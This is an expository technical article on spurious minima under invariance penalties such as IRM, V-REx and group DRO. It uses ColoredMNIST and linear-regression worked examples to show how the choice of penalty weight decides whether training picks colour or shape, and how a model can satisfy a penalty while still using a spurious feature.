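# Spurious low-loss minima under weakened robustness penalties

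## What are invariance penalties and spurious minima?

A machine-learning model learns by adjusting its parameters to lower its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are on a set of training examples. An invariance penalty is an extra term in the loss that is large when the model behaves differently on data from different sources. Developers add it to discourage the model from relying on patterns that hold in the training data but break elsewhere. Sometimes the penalty is too weak or measures the wrong thing, and training settles on a solution that relies on such a pattern. This solution, called a spurious minimum, fits the training data well, often better than any alternative, but fails on data where the pattern has changed.

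The usual test case is ColoredMNIST, a toy task that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It uses images from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and the model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that identifies every digit correctly agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to its noisy label, with some errors. The colour matches the label in 80% of one batch of training images and 90% of another. It matches in only 10% of the test images, so a model that has learned "red means high" is wrong on 90% of them.

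Each of the three colourings is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. Digit shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in all three. Colour is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training environments, but the relation changes elsewhere. The set-up imitates a problem with photographs. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from another show green pasture, a green background is an excellent clue to cows in those pictures, but it doesn't help identify a cow on a beach.

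### Why minimising average loss leads to colour

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the pooled training data without a robustness penalty. The two training environments each contain 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the dataset. In the pooled data, colour therefore matches the label 85% of the time, and shape matches it 75% of the time.

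A model could use both shape and colour, but its best guess would always be the label that colour indicates. That label is right about 94% of the time when shape agrees and about 65% of the time when shape disagrees, so shape affects only how confident the model should be.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, each +1 or −1. Using squared loss (half the squared difference between output and label), they could derive the best predictors exactly. Their paper gives the outputs below and the losses under reversed colour; the ERM predictor's two training losses follow from the squared-loss formula.

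| | ERM predictor | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour both point to +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| Loss where colour matches the label 90% of the time | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| Loss where colour matches 80% of the time | 0.269 | 0.375 |
| Loss where colour matches 10% of the time | 0.985 | 0.375 |

The ERM predictor is the best one for the pooled training data, and it also has a lower loss than the invariant predictor in each training environment. But when the colour is reversed, its loss is much higher than 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero.

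### The penalised objective

Nothing in the average loss distinguishes a stable pattern from an unstable one. The usual remedy is a second term that does:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,P(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, m for the number of training environments, and $R_e$ for the average loss in environment e, also known as its risk. P is the penalty and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much it counts. At λ = 0 the objective is plain ERM. The loss term has to stay, because a model that always outputs zero behaves identically everywhere and would satisfy most penalties perfectly. (Several papers write a sum over environments in place of the average, which changes only the scale on which one reads λ.)

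The best-known proposal started out as a constraint with no λ in it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

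IRM requires features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Colour does not meet this requirement, because a red digit is "high" with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal for both. Shape predicts the label correctly with probability 0.75 in each environment, so it meets the requirement.

The constraint is hard to handle, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. They fixed the classifier to the number 1, letting Φ do all the work, and measured how far that 1 is from being the best multiplier. The result is IRMv1:

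$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

IRMv1 requires that scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss in any environment. For the ERM predictor in the table, the derivative of the loss with respect to this scale is about −0.042 in the 90% environment, where colour is more reliable than the pooled average and larger outputs would lower the loss. It is about +0.042 in the 80% environment, where colour is less reliable and smaller outputs would lower the loss. The invariant predictor has a derivative of zero in both.

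V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, compares the losses directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

It requires the loss to be equal in every training environment. A colour-based model does better where colour is more reliable (0.167 against 0.269 in the table), so requiring equal losses discourages the model from relying on colour. Krueger and colleagues themselves point out that the method may have to raise the loss in the environment where the model does best.

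Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does without a penalty altogether. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied it for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Group DRO minimises the loss ℓ on whichever predefined group g of training examples has the highest loss. Its effect depends on how the groups are chosen. If they are the two ColoredMNIST environments, little changes, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in any mixture of the 80% and 90% environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues instead form groups from combinations of label and spurious attribute.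 On ColoredMNIST, high digits in green would then be a separate group, and a rule based on colour alone gets every example in that group wrong.

Group DRO's formula has no λ to set too low, but the method still depends on tuning. A large network can fit every training example, which brings its loss near zero in the worst group as well as on average, whichever features it uses. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO reliably improved on ERM only when they also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, through early stopping or, on their image tasks, an unusually strong penalty on the size of its parameters. So the term "weakened robustness penalty" has to cover weakening this regularisation too.

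### What exactly is a spurious minimum?

A spurious minimum is a local or global minimum of the training objective at which the model's predictions depend on a spurious feature.

A point θ\* is a local minimum of $J_\lambda$ if no nearby θ gives a lower value, and a global minimum if no θ anywhere gives a lower value. Trained networks rarely reach either exactly, so researchers tend to use a looser definition. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) count any parameters with loss below a small threshold as a minimiser.

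The cleanest test of whether a predictor rests on a spurious feature is to change that feature and nothing else. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, apart from cases of probability zero, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z been z. On ColoredMNIST, changing only a digit's colour lowers the ERM predictor's output from 0.889 to −0.308 and leaves the invariant predictor's output unchanged. Lubana and colleagues use a looser criterion that is easier to measure, which requires that the average loss not rise when the attribute is randomised. The ERM predictor also fails this test, as its loss rises from about 0.22 to about 0.58 with random colours.

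The strict test also catches milder cases. A model may always predict the class that matches the shape, but if its confidence changes with colour, its predictions still depend partly on colour.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which environments one cares about. If colour were always going to match the label 80 to 90% of the time, the ERM predictor would be the right one to use. Veitch and colleagues treat what counts as spurious as a judgement the analyst has to make for each application, and it can't be determined from the training loss.

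Optimisation theorists commonly use a similar phrase, "spurious local minimum", differently, to mean a local minimum that is not a global one. *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020) defines it this way. They worry that training gets stuck at a needlessly high loss. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) show in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training Problems* that such points are common for some kinds of network, while the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that they disappear in shallow networks with at least as many hidden-layer parameters as training examples.

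None of that helps with colour, because the ERM predictor, which relies on colour, is the global minimum of the average loss. It is therefore not spurious in the theorists' sense, and a perfect optimiser would find it. With a strong penalty, however, a colour-based solution may remain as a local minimum while the global minimum uses shape. The colour-based solution would then be spurious in both senses.

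### Three ways to end up in one

A model trained with an invariance penalty can still rely on colour for three different reasons, and each needs a different fix.

**λ is too small.** The penalty differs between the two solutions, but λ gives that difference too little weight. In the two-bit task, the ERM predictor has a summed training loss of 0.436 and the invariant predictor 0.750. At λ = 1, the IRMv1 penalty adds less than 0.004 to the ERM predictor's total, and the V-REx penalty adds less than 0.003. The objective's minimum therefore stays very close to the colour-based solution. Raising λ past a critical penalty weight gives the invariant solution the lower objective value.

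**The penalty does not favour the invariant solution.** If a spurious solution has a lower average loss than the invariant one and a penalty that is no higher, its total is lower for every λ, so raising λ does not help. Kamath and colleagues found that this happens with IRMv1 on close variants of ColoredMNIST, where predictors that use colour satisfy its condition exactly. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes such cases in terms of trade-offs. Another solution is at least as good on both terms and better on one, so no weighting of the terms can recover the invariant solution. Fixing this requires a different or additional penalty.

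**The optimiser fails to reach the better solution.** Here the invariant solution does have the lowest total, but gradient descent, which only takes small steps downhill, stops somewhere else. Kamath and colleagues report that common algorithms sometimes get caught in local minima of the IRMv1 objective even in the small two-bit task, so they had to list the candidate solutions and compare them directly. A different starting point or training schedule may help, while a larger λ can make the search harder.

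Chen and colleagues note that a fixed λ cannot reach certain trade-offs between loss and penalty, even when no other solution beats them on both. As λ rises, the minimum can then jump from a colour-based solution to one that barely predicts at all, skipping the invariant solution. In that case, no single value of λ selects the invariant solution, even though the penalty distinguishes it from the colour-based one.

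It can also be hard to tell from a failed model which reason applies. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tried to narrow it down in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. They first trained a network to use shape by removing the colour cue from ColoredMNIST images. They then continued training on the coloured images with six penalties, each at the largest λ in their search range, and the networks drifted back towards colour. Training began at the invariant solution, so failure to reach it cannot be the explanation. Either λ was too small or the penalty did not detect reliance on colour, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. For IRMv1, the calculation by Kamath and colleagues is evidence against the second possibility on this task, because a sufficiently strong penalty selects the shape-based predictor with unlimited data and squared loss. But a real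 network trains on a finite sample and can partly memorise it, so the calculation does not settle what happened in the experiment.

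## How strong must the penalty be, and what does too much cost?

In linear regression, one can calculate the penalty weight at which the invariant solution replaces the spurious one. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* that such a weight exists under fairly general conditions, and their smallest example can be worked through by hand.

They predict a label y from p candidate variables, all with mean zero. The label follows the same rule in every environment:

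$$y = \beta^{*\top}x + \varepsilon$$

Here β\* has nonzero coefficients only on the invariant variables, and ε is the part of the label that those variables don't explain. A spurious variable is correlated with ε. In the cow pictures, for example, the background helps predict the label where the animal's shape leaves the label uncertain.

### The objective and its critical weight

With m environments weighted equally, the objective is

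$$J_\lambda(\beta)=\frac1m\sum_e \mathbb E\big[(y^{(e)}-\beta^\top x^{(e)})^2\big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf 1\{\beta_j\neq 0\}\,\frac1m\sum_e\Big(\mathbb E\big[(y^{(e)}-\beta^\top x^{(e)})\,x_j^{(e)}\big]\Big)^2$$

The loss is the plain squared error, without the factor of one half used for the two-bit task. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\beta_j\neq 0\}$ is 1 if the model uses variable j and 0 otherwise. For each variable in use, the penalty squares the covariance between that variable and the model's errors, separately in each environment. If that covariance is not zero, adjusting the variable's coefficient would lower the loss in that environment. A penalty of zero therefore means that the coefficients are the best ones for the chosen variables in every environment at once, which is the IRM requirement in a form that fits linear regression. Variables the model does not use add nothing to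 the penalty, so the invariant solution has zero penalty even though its errors are correlated with the spurious variables.

Fan and colleagues prove that β\* is the unique global minimum for every λ above

$$\lambda^*=\kappa^{-3}\,\sup_{S}\frac{b_S}{d_S}$$

The supremum is over every set S of variables that includes at least one spurious variable, meaning one whose correlation with ε does not average to zero across the environments. The constant κ, at most 1, is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrices, and it is small when some variables are nearly redundant.

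The numerator $b_S$ is the mean bias, defined as the squared length of the average covariance between ε and the variables in S. A spurious variable pulls the best-fitting coefficients away from β\*, and $b_S$ measures the part of that pull that remains after averaging over environments. The larger $b_S$ is, the more pooled regression gains from using the spurious variable.

The denominator $d_S$ is the variance of the bias. It is the average squared distance of the best coefficients for S, fitted separately in each environment, from their mean. The penalty can detect only this variation. If a spurious variable introduces a large bias that is almost the same in every environment, using it lowers the loss a lot but adds little to the penalty, so λ has to be very large to compensate.

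The theorem requires that, for any set S that includes a spurious variable, the best coefficients differ between at least two environments. Without this identification condition, $d_S$ can be zero, and then no λ is large enough. Fan and colleagues call the condition nearly minimal. With normally distributed data, a set that violates it predicts the label equally stably in every environment, so one cannot tell from the data which set is right.

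### A worked example

The example has two variables:

$$x_1=\sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad y=x_1+\sqrt{0.5}\,\varepsilon_0,\qquad x_2=s\,y+\varepsilon_2$$

The three noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The label depends on x₁ in the same way in every environment. The label also affects x₂, and the strength s of that effect differs between environments. Fan and colleagues do not fix the values of s. The numbers below use s = 2 in one environment and s = 1 in the other.

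The invariant solution has a coefficient of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. Its loss is 0.50 in every environment, whatever s is. Pooled least squares, which is ERM for this model, has coefficients of 0.53 on x₁ and 0.32 on x₂. Its training loss is nearly half as large, at 0.26, and its penalty is only 0.017.

The invariant solution has a lower total of loss and penalty than the spurious solution once λ exceeds about 16.9. Dividing the difference in loss by the penalty gives a threshold of about 13.7, which is too low because it assumes the spurious solution is fixed. Its coefficients shift as λ rises, reducing the penalty while barely increasing the loss.

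| | Pooled least squares | Best solution using both variables at λ = 16.9 | Invariant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients on x₁ and x₂ | 0.53, 0.32 | 0.62, 0.28 | 1, 0 |
| Training loss | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.500 |
| Penalty | 0.0173 | 0.0138 | 0 |
| Total at λ = 16.9 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Loss in a new environment with s = −2 | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.50 |

In this example, the global minimum of the penalised objective is a spurious solution whenever λ is below the critical weight of 16.9. When the effect reverses to s = −2, pooled least squares (λ = 0) has a loss of 2.04, about twice that of a model that always outputs zero. Raising λ to just under 16.9 gives little protection, reducing the loss only to 1.76. Just above 16.9, the invariant solution becomes the global minimum and the loss drops to 0.50.

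The theorem's formula gives a far larger value for the same two environments, about 9,400. The theorem guarantees that the invariant solution wins above λ\*, but that solution may also win below it. The bound must hold for every data set with the same constants, so it is loose here by a factor of more than 500. The ratio of mean bias to variance of bias helps explain what raises or lowers the required weight, but it is not a reliable way to choose λ.

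### A larger λ does not remove the spurious minimum

Above λ = 16.9 the invariant solution has the lowest total, but the spurious solution is still a local minimum, as it is for every λ. When both coefficients are nonzero, both indicators equal 1, so the penalty is a sum of squares of linear functions of β and the whole objective is a convex quadratic with a single lowest point. That point moves from (0.53, 0.32) at λ = 0 to about (0.64, 0.28) as λ goes to infinity. Neither coefficient ever reaches zero, so every β close enough to the point also has two nonzero coefficients and a higher total. Even in the limit, the spurious solution's loss at s = −2 is about 1.72.

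The invariant solution is also a local minimum for any λ above zero, because giving x₂ even a tiny coefficient switches on its indicator, which adds about 0.625λ to the total. Raising λ past the critical weight therefore changes which minimum is lower but removes neither.

The indicator's derivative is zero wherever both coefficients are nonzero, so the gradient does not reflect the drop in penalty from removing x₂ altogether. Gradient descent that starts with coefficients of 1 and 0.001, right next to the invariant solution, will therefore move away from it and settle at the spurious minimum. The jump in the penalty makes this example extreme. IRMv1 and V-REx are smooth functions of a linear model's coefficients, so the argument does not carry over to them directly, although Kamath and colleagues found that gradient methods got stuck in local minima of IRMv1.

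In their main simulations, Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by using exhaustive search instead of gradient descent. They solve the quadratic for every subset of the variables and keep the subset with the lowest total. With the 12 variables in their simulation, there are 4,096 subsets. Exhaustive search is infeasible with 70 variables, so there they replace each indicator with a random switch and use gradient descent to train its probability of being on. At a fixed λ of 10, this worked well on simulated data. As the sample grew from 200 to 5,000 per environment, the squared error of the penalised method kept falling, while that of pooled least squares stayed at about 1.5. There is no proof that the gradient descent version finds the global minimum.

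A fully general fix is unlikely. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that merely deciding whether a non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and all covariances known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. The problem stays hard (under randomised reductions) when the identification condition holds, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose among many invariant solutions.

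Some special cases are easier. Gu and colleagues propose a penalty of the form $\lambda\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|$, where the weight $w_j$ measures how much the best prediction from variable j alone varies across environments. In the worked example, the best coefficient for x₁ alone is 1 in both environments, so its weight is zero. For x₂ alone it is 0.4 in one and 0.5 in the other, so x₂ is penalized. This objective is convex and has only one minimum. As λ increases, the coefficient on x₂ falls linearly from 0.32 to zero at λ ≈ 4.7, so here a larger λ does remove the spurious solution. (The penalty is on a different scale, so this value is not comparable with 16.9.) But the simple version makes the strong assumption that the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Relaxing it means comparing larger sets of variables, which again takes more computation.

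### Similar environments raise the threshold

For the two-variable example, Fan and colleagues show that the critical weight scales roughly as

$$\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{s_1-s_2}\right)^2$$

when the product s₁s₂ is not close to 1. The sum reflects how useful x₂ is on average, and the difference reflects how much its usefulness varies. Moving the two environments closer together while keeping the average of s at 1.5 shows the effect:

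| Values of s | Loss of pooled least squares | Its penalty | Squared ratio of sum to difference | λ at which the invariant solution wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.263 | 0.0173 | 9 | 16.9 |
| 1.75 and 1.25 | 0.243 | 0.0064 | 36 | 43 |
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0.237 | 0.0012 | 225 | 232 |

The spurious solution's loss hardly changes, but its penalty falls by a factor of 15, so λ has to rise to compensate. A λ of 50 would be more than strong enough in the top row but far too weak in the bottom one. Whether a given λ is strong enough therefore depends on how diverse the training environments are, which is worth measuring before training.

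Fan and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. They expect a reasonable critical weight if the usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) appears in 90% of the pictures in one environment and 60% in the other. They expect it to be still moderate at 51% and 53%, because the background is hardly worth using, and much larger at 90% and 89%. If the strength of the cue is taken, roughly, as its excess over 50%, the ratios of the two strengths' sum to their difference are about 1.7, 2 and 79.

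The penalty can fail even when the environments are very different. If s is 2 in one environment and 1/2 in the other, the best coefficient for x₂ alone is 0.4 in both, so a predictor that uses only x₂ has zero penalty. Its loss is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, which averages to 0.50, exactly the loss of the invariant solution. The two are therefore tied at every λ, which is a milder form of the failure that Kamath and colleagues found in IRMv1.

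### What a penalty below the threshold leaves in

With several spurious variables, a weak penalty can remove some and keep the rest. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a third feature in the animal pictures, whether the animal is standing or sitting. Suppose 95% of the pictures in one environment have the usual background and 95% have the usual posture. In the other environment, 90% have the usual background but only 70% have the usual posture. Posture varies more between the environments, so it has the lower ratio of usefulness to variation.

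As λ rises from zero, the best model at first uses shape, background and posture. Past one critical value it drops posture, and past a higher one it drops background too. Between the two values, the solution behaves much like ordinary regression on shape and background.

The spurious features that survive a weakened penalty are those that looked most stable in training, which are also the hardest to spot by comparing training environments. A developer who saw posture drop out might reasonably conclude that the penalty was working, even if other spurious features remained. Fan and colleagues offer this pattern as intuition under mild conditions, without a full theorem, but it follows from the same arithmetic as the two-variable case.

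### Why not simply make λ very large?

With unlimited data, the linear objective has no upper limit on λ, because the invariant solution has zero penalty and its objective value stays the same as λ grows. In finite samples, the covariances in the penalty contain sampling noise, so the invariant solution's measured penalty is small but not zero.

A model that uses no variables still has a penalty of exactly zero. In the worked example with 100 data points per environment, noise leaves the best predictor that uses x₁ alone with a penalty averaging about 0.00125. Always outputting zero has a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, but its total is lower once λ passes roughly 400. With 1,000 points per environment, that threshold is about 4,000. The useful range of λ therefore has an upper limit, which rises with more data, as well as a lower limit, which rises as the environments become more similar.

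The error bound that Fan and colleagues prove for their estimator has the same tension in it. For λ at least 1 and at least three times λ\*, the distance between the estimated coefficients and β\* is at most a constant times

$$\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{n\,m}}+\frac{p+\log m}{n}\right)$$

plus a term that grows when an invariant variable has a very small coefficient. Here n is the number of examples per environment. Doubling λ doubles the bound, and to bring the square-root term back down one needs four times as much data. This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the actual error grows in proportion.

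In practice, the range of workable penalties can be wide. In Fan and colleagues' 12-variable simulation, whose three invariant variables have coefficients of 3, 2 and −0.5, the method worked well for any λ from 15 to 3,000 but started to discard correct variables above that. They suggest a default such as 36 or 100 when the invariant signal is strong. That default suits their simulation, where the minimum workable λ is low, but the case in the bottom row of the table above would need a λ of 232.

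They also point out that one cannot choose λ by holding back some of the training data at random, as one would for ordinary regularisation, because using the spurious variable lowers the loss on held-out data from the same environments too. They recommend choosing the λ with the lowest worst-case loss on separate validation environments, or leaving out one training environment at a time. Leaving one out requires at least three environments, because with two the model trains on a single environment, where the best coefficients for any set of variables have zero penalty.

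### The best λ depends on how far the world will shift

Even with unlimited data, the invariant solution may not be the best choice. In the worked example, its loss is 0.50 in every environment. Pooled least squares has a lower loss wherever s lies between about 0.5 and 4.2, and a higher loss only outside that range. For someone who knows that s will stay near its training values, requiring invariance reduces accuracy without any benefit.

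Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, made this trade-off exact for one family of shifts. Their method uses an "anchor" A, a variable that records where the data came from, such as the laboratory or the experimental batch. They minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathbb E[\,Y-X^\top b\mid A\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

The penalty is large when the model's average error differs between values of the anchor. (The paper writes the weight as γ = λ + 1, so that γ = 1 is ordinary least squares.)

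Their main theorem applies to linear systems in which the anchor shifts the other variables up or down. In these systems, the penalised objective equals the worst-case loss over a set of future shifts. These shifts go in the directions the anchor moved the training data, and their squared size is at most λ + 1 times what it was in training. Choosing λ therefore means choosing how large a shift to prepare for. Plain least squares covers shifts as large as those in training, and an infinite λ covers shifts of any size.

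In their example, a hidden variable H affects both the input and the label. The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

The true causal effect of X on Y is 1. Least squares overestimates it at about 1.66, because X also carries information about H. At λ = 4 the coefficient comes out at about 1.29. Replacing A with a fixed shift of size t gives these mean squared errors:

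| | Coefficient | t = 1 (as in training) | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, λ = 0 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, λ = ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The middle row has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to √5 ≈ 2.24. The causal coefficient is perfectly stable, but it beats anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the causal coefficient unnecessarily conservative for prediction under smaller shifts.

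They also show that the causal coefficient is safe only against certain kinds of shift. If the shift acts on the hidden variable H instead of on X, the coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression, however large the shift.

This result may not carry over to ColoredMNIST, because the theorem covers linear models and shifts that add a constant to a variable. Reversing the link between colour and label, like changing s in the worked example, changes how one variable depends on another, and a bound on the size of additive shifts does not cover that. The convex penalty from Gu and colleagues comes closer, since each finite λ guards against a bounded change in the covariance between each variable and the label. In both methods, increasing λ moves the model smoothly from the most predictive solution to the invariant one, so an intermediate value is a reasonable choice in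 its own right. With the original penalty from Fan and colleagues, an intermediate λ may leave the model at a spurious minimum that fails badly under reversal.

### Can a strong penalty discard useful features?

The finite-sample argument above implies that too large a λ removes real signal along with spurious signal. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks trained with invariance penalties have this problem, which they call over-invariance. They define a model as over-invariant if it relies on only some of the invariant features, and those features predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in the test environment. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows from their horns alone. Horns are a stable cue and satisfy the penalty, but they don't help the classifier recognise a cow whose head is out of the frame.

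They looked for the effect in synthetic data with eight invariant and eight spurious input dimensions. After training small networks with IRMv1 and V-REx, they set all but a few inputs to zero and measured the size of the network's internal representation. Some invariant dimensions produced a much weaker response than others, which they take as a sign that the penalty suppresses them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the invariant dimensions had very different noise levels, and those differences alone could produce unequal responses. The plotted comparison also covers only networks trained with a penalty, and a network trained by ERM might well neglect the same dimensions.

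Wang and colleagues keep the invariance penalty and add a contrastive loss instead of lowering λ. The contrastive loss trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same example and different representations to different examples. To tell examples apart, the network has to retain more detail about each. They also set a fixed share of the representation's dimensions to zero when computing this loss, to discourage shortcuts. The full objective is the prediction loss, plus λ times the invariance penalty, plus a second weight times the contrastive loss.

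The addition made little difference on ColoredMNIST. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over five runs. Fishr is a penalty that matches gradients across environments.

| Penalty | Alone | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 65.30 ± 1.09 | 66.40 ± 1.39 |
| V-REx | 67.05 ± 0.84 | 67.50 ± 1.45 |
| Fishr | 69.18 ± 0.80 | 69.25 ± 0.81 |

ERM reached 14.18%. DivIL's gains range from 0.07 to 1.1 points, which is about the same as the variation between runs or smaller. Over-invariance is therefore not a major reason why these penalties fall short of the 75% that a perfect digit reader would get.

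The gains were larger on graph data. In Spurious-Motif, a synthetic task, the label depends on one part of a graph, while another part is correlated with the label in training. The baseline was CIGA, an invariance method designed for graphs. With one network design, DivIL raised accuracy from 65.45% to 70.03% at a medium level of spurious correlation and from 59.64% to 66.85% at a high level, though the standard deviations were between 3.7 and 6.6 points.

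The same paper has some evidence that penalties can reduce accuracy on real data. ERM scored higher than both IRM and V-REx on five of six drug-discovery tests. Several of those differences are well within the noise, but the results show no general benefit that would justify a strong penalty by default.

In a language experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on a different collection of sentence pairs. ERM, IRM and DivIL scored within about a point of one another on the "matched" part of the test set. On the "mismatched" part, ERM scored 54.7%, IRM 55.5% and DivIL 59.2%. Removing the contrastive loss from DivIL lowered its score to 56.6%. Removing only the invariance penalty lowered it to 57.1%, still 2.4 points above ERM. Contrastive training therefore helps even without an invariance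 penalty that could cause over-invariance, so at least part of DivIL's improvement may have nothing to do with correcting that problem.

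## Can a model satisfy the penalty and still use a spurious feature?

A model can satisfy the penalty and still use a spurious feature. Its penalty is zero, so if its training loss is also lower than that of the invariant solution, no increase in λ can rule it out.

### A counterexample with two bits

Kamath and colleagues found such a model in the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST by changing only the noise levels. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ is Y flipped with probability α, and the colour bit X₂ is Y flipped independently with probability β. The pair (α, β) defines each environment, and only β differs between environments. In the original task, the training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9).

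With squared loss, a predictor f has zero IRMv1 penalty (no slight rescaling of its outputs would lower the loss) if, in every training environment e,

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)\big]=0$$

Consider predictors of the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, which treat the two labels symmetrically. Write a = 1 − 2α for the correlation between shape and label, and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ for the correlation between colour and label. The condition becomes

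$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab_e\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b_e\,w_2$$

This has to hold for two different values of $b_e$, so the terms that contain $b_e$ must balance on their own, which gives w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0. If w₂ = 0, what remains is the invariant predictor aX₁ and the predictor that always outputs zero. If instead w₁ = 1/(2a), then

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These two extra solutions use colour. They exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means α below about 0.146 or above 0.854. (Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation.)

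In the original task α is 0.25, so a is 0.5 and the number under the root is negative. The extra solutions therefore don't exist, and a strong IRMv1 penalty selects shape, as it should. The penalty fails in a case with less noise in the shape, where the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). There a is 0.8, and one of the extra solutions has weights of 0.625 on shape and 0.331 on colour. In the table, "scalar IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity, and "true IRM" is the original constraint, which allows any classifier on top of the representation.

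| | ERM | Scalar IRM | True IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour both point to +1 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.8 |
| Output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1 | 0.446 | 0.294 | 0.8 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Loss in the reversed environment (0.1, 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

(The 0.28 is the published figure. The ERM outputs in the table actually give about 0.30, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

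Scalar IRM does worse than ERM under reversal because it puts more weight on colour (0.33 against 0.25). As λ rises from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM column to the scalar IRM column, so a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on colour, the feature the penalty was meant to remove.

Adding more training environments of the same kind doesn't help either. The condition is linear in $b_e$, so a predictor that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them, including the reversed one. Scalar IRM still returns the colour-based solution when the average β in training is below about 0.28. With logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, it fails in the same way when α is below 0.077.

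### Why the condition lets colour through

True IRM requires that, in every environment, the examples that get a particular output have an average label equal to that output. The scalar IRM solution violates this condition. It is overconfident when both bits point to +1, where it outputs 0.956 but the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. It is underconfident when shape points to +1 and colour to −1, where it outputs 0.294 but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5.

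Multiplying every output by the same number cannot correct both errors, because a smaller multiplier would improve the overconfident outputs and worsen the underconfident ones. The two effects cancel exactly in each environment, even the reversed one, where the output of 0.956 now goes with an average label of zero.

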